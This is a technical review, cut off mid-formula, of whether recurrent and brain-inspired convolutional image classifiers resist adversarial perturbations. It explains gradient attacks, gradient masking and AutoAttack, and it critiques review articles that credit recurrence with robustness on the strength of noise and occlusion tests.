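# Adversarial robustness of brain-inspired recurrent convolutional networks under strong attacks

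## Recurrent convolutional networks and how their robustness is measured

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which applies the same small filters at every position. In most of these networks, activity flows only from the pixels up to the class label. In the primate visual system, neurons also receive input from neighbours in their own area and from higher areas. A *recurrent convolutional network* copies this arrangement. Its units also take input from their own layer or from higher layers, and they update over several rounds while the input image stays the same.

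Machine-learning researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny, deliberately computed changes to an image can make an accurate network mislabel it, even though people usually don't notice them. Several groups have since reported that networks with recurrent connections, or with front ends modelled on the retina and the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision), withstand such changes better than ordinary feedforward networks. The strength of this evidence depends on the attack used in each study, and judging it requires knowing what a recurrent network computes and what a robustness percentage measures.

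### The update rule

The units of a convolutional layer form *feature maps*. All units in one map share the same weights (the *kernel*) and differ only in which small patch of the layer below they take input from. Each unit sums its patch, weighted by the kernel, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, added lateral and top-down connections to this bottom-up scheme. Leaving out the indices for position and feature map, their rule for layer $m$ at time step $\tau$ is

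$$z_{\tau,m} = W^{b}_m * h_{\tau,m-1} \;+\; W^{l}_m * h_{\tau-1,m} \;+\; W^{t}_m * h_{\tau-1,m+1} \;+\; b_m, \qquad h_{\tau,m} = \omega\big(\max(0, z_{\tau,m})\big).$$

Here $*$ is convolution, $h_{\tau,0}$ is the image, and $b_m$ is the constant. The bottom-up term uses the activity of the layer below at the current step. The lateral and top-down terms use activity from one step earlier, in the layer itself and the layer above, respectively. The function $\omega$ is local response normalisation, which divides each unit's output by a quantity that grows with the activity of nearby feature maps at the same position, making those maps compete.

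The rule gives four networks. B keeps only the bottom-up term and needs only one time step. BL adds the lateral term, BT adds the top-down term, and BLT has both. At the first step there is no earlier activity, so Spoerer and colleagues set the recurrent inputs to zero. The first step of BLT is therefore an ordinary feedforward pass, and the recurrent weights have no effect until the second step.

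Their networks were small, with two hidden layers and a readout, and ran for four time steps. Pooling between the hidden layers halved the height and width of the maps, so the top-down path used a transposed convolution to enlarge the upper maps to fit the lower layer. The readout produced class probabilities at every step. Training summed the error over all four steps, which rewarded early correct answers, while the reported accuracy came from the last step.

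*Unrolling* means writing out the time steps in sequence as a single deep feedforward computation. In BLT, the longest route through that computation goes from the image to layer 1, up to layer 2, back down to layer 1 at the next step, and so on. After four steps it has passed through eight layer applications, compared with five in BL and two in B. The extra depth adds few weights because every step reuses the same kernels. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy in biological vision*, Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) unrolled a larger BL network and gave each convolution its own weights. This raised the parameter count from 28.9 million to 212.7 million for the same sequence of operations. Because an unrolled recurrent network is a differentiable function of the image, every gradient attack on feedforward networks applies to it in principle,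 although the unrolled steps can hide the useful gradient from an attacker.

### Why neuroscientists expected recurrence to help

The anatomical argument for recurrence is that the ventral visual pathway, which supports object recognition, has feedforward and feedback connections in similar densities, and it would be odd if half of that wiring did nothing for recognition. Object information in the primate brain also keeps developing after the first feedforward sweep could have finished, and responses to partly hidden objects come later than responses to fully visible ones. Masking, which is thought to cut recurrent processing short, disrupts recognition of partly hidden objects. Some cells signal which of two overlapping objects owns a border, and Spoerer and colleagues noted that the models that reproduce these cells all have lateral or top-down connections. Their 2020 paper added that recurrence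 lets a brain of fixed size reuse the same neurons for longer on a difficult image. However, within about 150 milliseconds the inferior temporal cortex encodes objects in a form that tolerates changes of size and position, which leaves little time for feedback from distant areas.

Spoerer and colleagues tested occlusion and random noise, not adversarial perturbations. They did not expect recurrence to help with independent Gaussian noise, because such noise averages out, so a linear filter that is optimal for detecting a fixed feature stays optimal when the noise is added. An adversarial perturbation does not average out, because the adversary chooses every pixel change to push the output in the same direction.

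### Perturbation budgets and robust accuracy

Let $f$ be a network that gives one score (a *logit*) per class, and let $x$ be an image whose correct label is $y$. An *adversarial example* is an image $x+\delta$ that the network assigns to some class other than $y$, where $\delta$ is a perturbation small enough that the correct label is still $y$. The attacker may use any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which most of the work on this subject uses, the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. Image files usually store each colour channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

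Budgets under different norms are hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. But the $\ell_2$ budget lets an attacker change a few pixels by much more than 8/255, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly for every perturbation within the budget:

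$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i\Big].$$

Since $\delta=0$ is among the permitted perturbations, robust accuracy can never exceed *clean accuracy*, the accuracy on unaltered images.

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard for $\ell_p$ budgets even when the network has a single layer (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021, *RobustBench*). Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on an image, but when an attack fails, a search with a different step size or more steps may still succeed. The share of images still classified correctly is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave this bound far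 too high.

Certification methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is often very loose. The lower and upper bounds are occasionally close. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, the public benchmark that Croce and colleagues maintain, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an attacked accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For networks in the rest of the literature on brain-inspired vision, usually only an upper bound is available.

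### How an attacker uses the gradient

Most attacks start from the loss $L(x,y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Close to $x$ the loss is roughly linear, $L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L$. Within an $\ell_\infty$ budget that expression is largest when every pixel value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient. This gives the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

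$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Each change is tiny, but thousands of them act together. FGSM takes one step, however, and trusts the linear approximation across the whole budget. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient at each:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big),$$

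where $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the result back to within $\epsilon$ of the original image and into the valid pixel range. The attacker often begins from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the whole procedure from several such points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 with steps of 2/255, and ten steps in training but twenty in testing. Ten such steps can cover 20/255, enough to cross the permitted region from one side to the other.

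In a recurrent network the image enters at every time step, so the gradient is a sum, $\nabla_x L = \sum_\tau \partial L/\partial x_\tau$, where $x_\tau$ is the copy of the image shown at step $\tau$. Computing the term for an early copy requires backpropagating through all the later steps. An *end-to-end attack* differentiates the network's actual output and computes the entire sum. A *first-pass attack* differentiates only the output of the first feedforward sweep, which takes less computation but ignores the recurrent weights.

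Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A *white-box attack* assumes full knowledge of the network and its weights. In a *transfer attack* the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and applies it to another, in the hope that both make the same mistakes. By that definition a first-pass attack is close to a transfer attack from the network's own feedforward part. A *gradient-free attack* uses only the network's outputs. One common example, SPSA, nudges the image in a random direction $v$ of plus and minus ones, compares the loss on either side, and averages many estimates of the form

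$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+\sigma v,y)-L(x-\sigma v,y)}{2\sigma}\,v$$

to get an approximate gradient, with $\sigma$ a small step. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker has designed for the particular defence, and it may combine any of these. White-box attackers can always run a gradient-free attack too, so with competent tuning their results should be at least as strong.

### Gradient masking

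*Gradient masking* occurs when a network's gradients are misleading or useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The network then scores well against gradient attacks without being robust. Gomes (2022) lists the usual warning signs in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. Gradient-free attacks do better than white-box ones, accuracy does not fall as the budget grows, or an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images. The last should be impossible, since such an attacker could turn every image uniformly grey. Gomes adds a large gap between a single-step attack and a many-step attack as another sign. In the masked networks that Gomes examined, the loss rose sharply very close to the image and then dropped again, so one long step in the gradient direction overshot the adversarial examples.

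FGSM can greatly overstate a network's robustness. Gomes trained one CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255, and it kept 73% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD. Another, trained with FGSM at 16/255, had a clean accuracy of 71% but scored 88.5% on images that FGSM had perturbed by 16/255, so the attack raised its accuracy. An undefended ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer network) still classified 43% of images correctly under FGSM at 8/255, but none under PGD. The percentages come in half-point steps, which suggests a small test sample, but the gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error.

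A defence can also pass the usual checks and be less robust than they suggest. In Gomes's tests at 8/255, a published defence called Adversarial Interpolation kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 73% under SPSA, a quite different kind of attack. AutoAttack, a stronger standard attack, reduced its accuracy to 39%. One sign of the problem was that the unbounded attack left 4% of images correctly classified, when it should have left none.

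### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a fixed sequence of four attacks, and each one runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust if it survives all four. Croce and colleagues list the components as follows:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with the *difference of logits ratio* as its loss.
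- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, where PGD searches for the highest loss inside a fixed budget.
- Square, a gradient-free attack that alters randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that help.

The second loss deals with a simple form of masking. If a network multiplies all its logits by a hundred, its decisions stay the same, but the probability of the correct class rounds to one and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. Writing $z_i$ for the logits and $z_{\pi_1}\ge z_{\pi_2}\ge z_{\pi_3}$ for the three largest, the replacement loss is

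$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The factor of a hundred cancels out. The current form of this attack is targeted, meaning it tries particular wrong classes one after another, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes. The user does not set a step size, which removes the most common way of accidentally running a weak attack.

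AutoAttack is not reliable for every brain-inspired network. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model from their leaderboard because no standard attack evaluates them reliably: models whose gradients are zero over most of the input space, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem while classifying. A BLT network with a fixed number of steps falls into none of these groups. A model of V1 that adds random noise to its activity falls into the second, and a network that reaches its answer by iteratively reducing a prediction error may well fall into the third.

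AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even within the permitted class of defences. One such defence, k-winners-take-all, silences all but the most active units in each layer, which resembles competition among neurons. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 18.50%. Square, which has no access to gradients, had lowered accuracy by more than ten points beyond the white-box attacks, a sign that the estimate might be too high. When Croce and colleagues ran Square with 30 random restarts instead of the standard one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

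The model on the leaderboard most similar to a recurrent network is probably a *neural ODE*, a block whose activity evolves in continuous time according to a learned differential equation. It sits on top of an already robust network that scores 66.56%. The combined model reached 71.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of almost five points, but perturbations transferred from the underlying network cut this to 64.20%, slightly below that network's own score.

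### Adversarial training and the reference levels

The defence that has held up best is *adversarial training*, in which each training step first attacks the current network and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Formally it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big],$$

with $\theta$ the network's weights and a few steps of PGD standing in for the inner maximum. The method is expensive. Ten PGD steps need ten extra forward and backward passes per batch of images, and in a recurrent network each of those passes runs through every time step. The quality of the inner attack also matters, as the two FGSM-trained networks above show: both learned to defeat FGSM and nothing else.

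The table gives robust accuracies under AutoAttack for networks with and without this training. The CIFAR-10 values come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual budget is 4/255. The ImageNet values come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compiled the RobustBench entries, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 randomly chosen validation images.

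| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 8/255** | | | |
| WideResNet-94-16, adversarial, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| ResNet-18, adversarial, no extra data | 85.71% | 52.48% | RobustBench |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
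| **ImageNet, 4/255** | | | |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse, adversarial | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | 78.8% | 60.1% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ResNet-101, adversarial | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |

On CIFAR-10, a network with MeanSparse, an operation added after training, scores 75.28% under plain AutoAttack, higher than RobustBench's top-ranked model. Bunzel counts it as the most robust model, but RobustBench ranks it second because a version of Auto-PGD that approximates the gradient through MeanSparse lowers its score to 73.10%. The ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.12% may be a little high too. That network is a Swin-L transformer, so ConvNeXt-L, at about 60%, is a better comparison for a convolutional design. Bunzel found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024, so these records have stood for some time.

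Size and training data account for much of the spread in robust accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 network is very large and trained on 300 million additional images, whereas most brain-inspired networks are small and trained only on the standard training set. The ResNet-18, at about 52%, is a fair comparison for them. On ImageNet, the 30 listed models average 46.69%. Bunzel finds that robust networks also have lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

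The choice of attack changes these numbers less than it changes those of masked networks. In Reznik and colleagues' results, the four adversarially trained networks score 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 steps. The drops of 30 or 70 points between two attacks in Gomes's masked networks are a different phenomenon.

The relevant reference for a network with ordinary training is zero robust accuracy, so even 20% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would be a substantial result if the attack was sound. Four published defences at the bottom of the leaderboard, two of them from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, give some reason to doubt such results. They classify 0.00% to 1.35% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, with clean accuracies of 89% to 94%.

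## What review articles claimed and what the cited studies tested

Reviews of brain-inspired vision differ considerably in how much adversarial robustness they credit it with. Li, Ke and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim, in *Advances in Brain-Inspired Deep Neural Networks for Adversarial Defense*. They write that bio-inspired mechanisms contribute significantly to adversarial defence, particularly under white-box attack, where they see "clear advantages over the traditional defense methods". They mainly mean adversarial training, which they call unreliable because it requires a lot of computation and generalises poorly.

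Their main numerical evidence is a comparison of networks on ImageNet photographs. VOneResNet-50 is ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with a fixed, noisy model of V1 at its front. "Common corruptions" are accidental damage, such as random noise or lost contrast, rather than changes chosen to fool the network.

| Network | Clean images | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Mean of attacks and corruptions |
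|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% |
| VOneResNet-50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% |

Adversarial training is 1.2 points more accurate than VOneResNet-50 on white-box attacks. VOneResNet-50 has the higher mean score across attacks and corruptions because of its lead on corruptions. The figures support a narrower claim, that VOneResNet-50 nearly matches adversarial training on these attacks while being 9.3 points more accurate on clean images and 7.7 points more accurate on corrupted ones.

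Even that depends on how strong the attacks were. The ordinarily trained network still scores 16.4%, so the white-box column probably includes attack budgets much smaller than the usual one. The V1 model's random noise is another reason for caution, because randomness can hide the true gradient from an attacker. Li and colleagues explain this in their general account of defences, and add that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of nine gradient-hiding defences from a single 2018 conference, but they do not repeat the warning when they describe the V1 model.

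They also overstate the case against adversarial training when they say that a trained network can defend only against the attacks used in its training. That holds for Gomes's FGSM-trained networks, but the adversarially trained networks in Reznik and colleagues' tests lost only a few points when AutoAttack replaced PGD.

Li and colleagues list eight representative models of "biologically inspired adversarial defense". They report an adversarial test or adversarial training for three of them: the V1 front end, a model of uneven sampling in the retina, and a method that combines adversarial training with edge maps. None of these three relies on lateral or feedback connections for its claimed robustness. For the other five, they describe tests on corrupted images, changed lighting or occlusion. They connect these tests to adversarial defense by suggesting that different types of noise can count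 as a form of adversarial attack.

### Surround modulation

Only one of those five models, from Hasani, Soleymani and Aghajan (2019), is built around lateral connections. It imitates *surround modulation*, in which many V1 neurons respond less to a pattern when the surrounding part of the image contains a similar one. The model applies a fixed kernel to a layer's activation maps. The kernel is a narrow excitatory Gaussian minus a broader inhibitory one, so each unit receives positive input from close neighbours and negative input from more distant ones. In effect, it subtracts whatever is uniform across a region and leaves edges and other local differences.

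According to Li and colleagues' summary of the study, the modified networks in most cases reached the baseline's accuracy with fewer optimisation steps or less training data. Their activity was sparser and less correlated. They also coped better with drastic lighting changes, occlusion and clutter, but the summary does not mention adversarial attacks.

Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surround modulation can make networks more robust against adversarial attacks. Their example is a partly hidden traffic sign that a car's vision system must recognise, and they attribute the success to "top-down feedback connections and attention mechanisms". The network they have just described has neither, only a fixed lateral kernel. The example also conflates ordinary occlusion with adversarial attack. An attacker can choose what to stick on a sign and where, and a study of ordinary occlusion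 does not test that.

### The argument from generative inference

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) make a more careful claim in *Going in circles is the way forward*, crediting networks that perform *generative inference* with resisting adversarial perturbations. They discuss these perturbations briefly, and most of their review concerns other benefits of recurrence, such as fitting a deep computation into a small network and spending more time on harder images.

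Such a network contains a model of how the world produces images. Let $x$ be the image and $z$ the hypothesised causes, such as which objects are present and where. The model factorises their joint probability as

$$p(x,z) = p(z)\,p(x\mid z).$$

Feedback connections can implement $p(x\mid z)$ by predicting the lower-level activity that a hypothesis implies. The network compares this prediction with its input, revises the hypothesis, and repeats until the two match. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, gives weight to any feature that reliably separates the categories in its training data, even one that explains very little of the image. An adversary can alter such a feature with a tiny perturbation. A network that has to explain the whole image should rely less on such features.

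Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite as evidence two models that were more robust to adversarial perturbations, one by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) and one by Schott and colleagues (2018). They add that these were simple networks applied to easy classification problems and could not yet compete on harder benchmarks. The title of Schott and colleagues' paper limits their model to MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. RobustBench excludes models that solve an optimisation problem while classifying because they are hard to attack reliably.

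The argument does not apply to most recurrent convolutional networks. Training adjusts the top-down connections of a network like BLT to improve classification, not to predict the image. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte claim that ordinary lateral connections improve recognition of partly hidden objects and that one design of these connections increases robustness to image perturbations, including occlusion.

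Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte also emphasise that a recurrent network is equivalent to its unrolled feedforward version. Both have exactly the same adversarial examples. Recurrent wiring alone therefore can't rule out adversarial examples, and any advantage has to come from the weights that training finds when the steps must share them. To test for such an advantage, they recommend matching the recurrent and feedforward networks on the number of parameters or on the computational graph.

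### The studies of lateral connections

Besides the Hasani and Spoerer groups, two teams published early and widely varied tests of lateral connections. At the Allen Institute for Brain Science, Hu and Mihalas added lateral connections learned without labels in *Convolutional neural networks with extra-classical receptive fields* (2018), and Iyer, Hu and Mihalas developed the theory behind them in *Contextual Integration in Cortical and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Montobbio, Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues derived the lateral connections from the feedforward filters in *KerCNNs* (2019).

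| Study | Lateral mechanism | Test images | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoerer and colleagues, 2017 | Learned kernels, with and without top-down input | Occluded digits, random noise | None |
| Hasani and colleagues, 2019, as summarised by Li and colleagues | Fixed kernel, excitatory centre and inhibitory surround | Ordinary images, changed lighting, occlusion, clutter | None reported |
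| Hu and Mihalas | Weights from feature co-occurrence, applied once | MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random noise | None |
| Iyer and colleagues | The same, split into component parts | MNIST with random noise | None |
| Montobbio and colleagues | Kernels computed from filter similarity, applied repeatedly | Four datasets with occluding patches, shifted strips and FGSM | One-step FGSM |

Hu and Mihalas first trained an ordinary network with two convolutional layers and froze its weights. They then measured how often pairs of features occurred together. Let $c_j^m$ be the feedforward response of the unit for feature $j$ at position $m$. The lateral weight from feature $k$ at position $n$, and the unit's final response, are

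$$W_{jk}^{mn}=\frac{\langle c_j^m c_k^n\rangle}{\langle c_j^m\rangle\langle c_k^n\rangle}-1, \qquad f_j^m = c_j^m\Big(1+\alpha\sum_k\sum_{n\ne m}W_{jk}^{mn}\,c_k^n\Big),$$

where the angle brackets average over training images and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the lateral input. The weight is zero when two features co-occur at chance level and positive when they co-occur more often. Evidence from the neighbourhood thus strengthens features that usually appear in such surroundings. Iyer and colleagues interpret this as approximate Bayesian inference, in which a unit's activity stands for the probability that its feature is present.

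The lateral connections helped most on badly damaged digits. When salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots) replaced half the pixels in MNIST images, the connections raised accuracy from 46.9% to 63.3%. On clean digits, they lowered it from 98.8% to 97.1%. On CIFAR-10, they raised accuracy under noise by about one to three points. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, helped more on the digits, raising the plain network's accuracy from 46.9% to 72.7% at the same noise level. Adding the lateral connections to that regularised network raised accuracy to 78.9%. On CIFAR-10, adding them to a regularised network made almost no difference.

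In their 2020 study, Iyer and colleagues replaced the learned lateral weights with uniform ones as a control. The benefit disappeared (47.9%, against 48.3% for the plain network and 63.0% with learned weights), so the co-occurrence statistics do matter. They ran the lateral step only once, arguing that its effect is small enough to make further rounds unnecessary. They described the result as a feedforward model, and with a single lateral step it barely qualifies as a recurrent convolutional network.

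In their introduction, Hu and Mihalas suggest that recurrent connections in the brain may provide some immunity to adversarial attacks. The only attack they tested was added noise, which they describe as "a random, non-targeted adversarial attack". Both papers leave adversarial images to future experiments.

Montobbio and colleagues did run a gradient attack. In a KerCNN, the lateral kernel $K$ of a layer measures how similar the layer's filters are to each other at each relative position. It adds no trainable parameters. The layer computes its feedforward response once and then repeatedly updates it:

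$$h^{t}=\tfrac12\big(K*h^{t-1}+h^{t-1}\big).$$

The weights in $K$ are positive and normalised to sum to one, so each update mixes a unit's activity with a weighted average of its neighbours' activity. This lets activity spread across a gap left by an occluding patch. It may also smooth out small pixel-level disturbances, which would explain any gain against FGSM more simply than contour completion would.

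The authors trained each network on clean images and tested it on perturbed ones. On MNIST at a budget of 0.15, the base network kept 38.1% accuracy under FGSM and the best KerCNN kept 69.2%. The CIFAR-10 results were lower:

| FGSM budget on CIFAR-10 | Base network | Best KerCNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| 0.005 | 42.9% | 51.3% |
| 0.010 | 21.8% | 35.6% |
| 0.015 | 10.8% | 25.6% |
| 0.020 | 5.3% | 18.7% |
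| 0.025 | 2.9% | 13.5% |

If the budget is a fraction of the pixel range, 0.025 is slightly more than 6/255, which is below the usual 8/255. Montobbio and colleagues also standardised their images before classification. If they applied the perturbation after that step, the pixel changes were even smaller.

The gains are consistent, but they are weak evidence of robustness. Gomes's undefended ResNet-18 scored far higher than 13.5% under FGSM at 8/255, yet PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Montobbio and colleagues also picked the best number of lateral updates separately for each budget, from 16 combinations on CIFAR-10 and 36 on MNIST, whereas a deployed network would have to fix this number in advance. They report that networks with two or three steps per layer beat the base network in practically all tasks, so the selection probably inflates the gains but isn't their only source.

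It is also unclear which network's gradient they used. Their example images were made by applying FGSM to the base network. If the accuracy tests used the same images, the base network faced a white-box attack and the KerCNN only a transfer attack, which would favour the KerCNN. Running PGD through all of the KerCNN's updates would have been straightforward.

In a more direct test of recurrence, Montobbio and colleagues also trained networks with learned lateral kernels like those of Spoerer and colleagues, shrinking the feedforward filters to keep the number of parameters equal. In most experiments, these recurrent networks were no more accurate than the base network on perturbed images. They beat the KerCNN only on MNIST, under FGSM with perturbation sizes above 0.2, when the lateral connections were in the first layer. Spoerer and colleagues had found clear benefits from recurrence, but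 they trained their networks on cluttered digits. Learned lateral connections seem to help mainly with the kinds of difficulty the networks were trained on.

### Why noise and occlusion are weaker tests

The word "robustness" covers all of these tests, so it is easy to apply a result from one to another. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) write that researchers have linked robustness in artificial networks to recurrence, citing three references. They define robustness as maintaining reliable computation under perturbations, which includes fog and flicker as well as gradient attacks. Their sentence about recurrence does not specify which kind of perturbation the link concerns.

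The difference is large, and the linear approximation behind FGSM shows roughly how large. Let $g$ be the gradient of the network's score for an image with $d$ pixel values. Independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the score by an amount whose standard deviation is $\sigma\|g\|_2$. An adversary who may change each value by $\epsilon$ and knows $g$ can change it by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. If the entries of $g$ have similar magnitudes, then $\|g\|_1=\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2$, and the two effects are equal when

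$$\epsilon = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt d$ is about 55. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mildest level Hu and Mihalas used, therefore typically moves the score as much as a worst-case change of 0.0018 per value, about half of one grey level out of 255. The ratio between the two is somewhat smaller in practice because real gradients are uneven, and networks are not linear over large perturbations. Still, a network could easily pass the noise test and fail against an adversary that can change each value by up to 1/255.

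Robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial attacks can still improve together, for instance if lateral smoothing shrinks the whole gradient. Measuring how much of the improvement holds against an adversary requires attacking the network.

Occlusion also leaves part of the image intact, and lateral connections can use that part to fill in what is missing. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, however, an adversarial attacker can alter every pixel, including those that supply the context. In Hu and Mihalas's rule, the neighbours' activity multiplies a unit's response, so an attacker who differentiates through the rule can perturb the surroundings to strengthen the wrong feature.

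Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested both kinds of robustness in their own recurrent model, which follows the wiring of the fly's visual system. It still detected approaching objects under noise, flicker and fog, but its accuracy collapsed when they optimised the texture on the object's surface to make the model fail.

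## How recurrence can hide gradients from an attacker

A fair attack on a recurrent network needs the gradient of the network as users will run it, which is easy to get wrong because the network runs over several time steps. An attacker who unrolls only some of those steps gets a weaker attack, and sometimes one that changes the image in the wrong direction. Gradient attacks on unrolled recurrent networks go back at least to *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016).

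### The gradient through every time step

Collect the activity of all layers at step $t$ into one vector $h_t$, and let $F$ stand for one complete update of the network with the image $x$ held on:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x), \qquad h_0 = 0, \qquad t = 1,\dots,T.$$

The loss depends on the final activity, $L(h_T)$. A small change in $x$ reaches $h_t$ by two routes. It enters directly, because the image is still on the input, and it enters through $h_{t-1}$, which the same change has already altered. Let $B_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F$ with respect to the image at step $t$, and $J_t$ the matrix of derivatives with respect to the previous activity (the step-to-step *Jacobian*). Then

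$$\frac{dh_t}{dx} = B_t + J_t\,\frac{dh_{t-1}}{dx}.$$

Substituting this rule into itself until it reaches the first step gives the full gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} B_t^{\top}\, J_{t+1}^{\top} J_{t+2}^{\top}\cdots J_T^{\top}\;\nabla_{h_T} L .$$

Each term is the contribution of the image copy shown at step $t$. This contribution passes through $T-1$ Jacobians for the first copy and none for the last.

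An attack can lose part of this sum in three common ways. A first-pass attack replaces $L(h_T)$ with $L(h_1)$, so its gradient is $B_1^{\top}\nabla_{h_1}L$, which contains no Jacobian. Researchers have attacked CNN-F, a network with generative feedback, both this way and end to end.

A truncated attack computes the correct output but keeps only the last $k$ terms of the gradient. Every missing term contains at least $k$ Jacobians. If each Jacobian multiplies a vector's length by at most $\rho<1$, the missing part is at most proportional to $\rho^k/(1-\rho)$, and truncation has little effect on the gradient. If $\rho$ is close to one or above it, the missing part may be large.

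A *stopped gradient* is an instruction in the code to treat an intermediate activity as a constant. Programmers use it in training to save memory or keep learning stable. If it remains between the time steps during an attack, the gradient includes only the term for $t=T$. The software still returns a gradient of the right shape, so the missing terms can't be detected from the attack's output.

### A two-unit example

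Suppose the input is a single number $x$, and the network has two units, $a$ and $b$. Unit $b$ responds with $2x$ at the first step. Unit $a$ is excited by the input and, from the second step on, inhibited by $b$:

$$a_1 = 3 + x, \qquad b_1 = 2x, \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 + x - 0.9\,b_1) = 3 - 0.8x,$$

where ReLU is the nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero (it has no effect here, since the sum stays positive). The deployed network reports $a_2$. The input is $x=1$, the budget is 0.1, and the attacker wants to make $a_2$ as small as possible.

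| Attacker's gradient | Derivative | $x$ after the attack | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 1.0 | 2.20 |
| First pass only | +1 | 0.9 | 2.28 |
| Second step, with the gradient stopped at $b_1$ | +1 | 0.9 | 2.28 |
| All steps | +1 − 1.8 = −0.8 | 1.1 | 2.12 |

An attacker who uses only the first pass's gradient sees that $a$ grows with $x$, so they lower $x$ to reduce $a_2$. Lowering $x$ also weakens the inhibition from $b$, and this effect is larger, so $a_2$ rises. If the network's decision changes when $a_2$ falls below 2.15, this attacker concludes that the network is robust, even though an attack using the full gradient changes the decision easily. More steps don't help the first-pass attack because every step lowers $x$, and a larger budget raises $a_2$ further. With a budget of 1, $x$ reaches 0 and $a_2$ rises to 3.

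The size of the inhibition decides whether the shortcut fails. If the weight from $b$ to $a$ were −0.4 instead of −0.9, the full derivative would be +0.2, and a sign-based attack from the first pass would do exactly as well as one from the full gradient. Real images have thousands of input values, and recurrence may reverse the gradient for some of them and not for others. To a linear approximation, an attack that moves every value by $\epsilon$ changes the score by

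$$\epsilon\,(2q-1)\,\|g\|_1,$$

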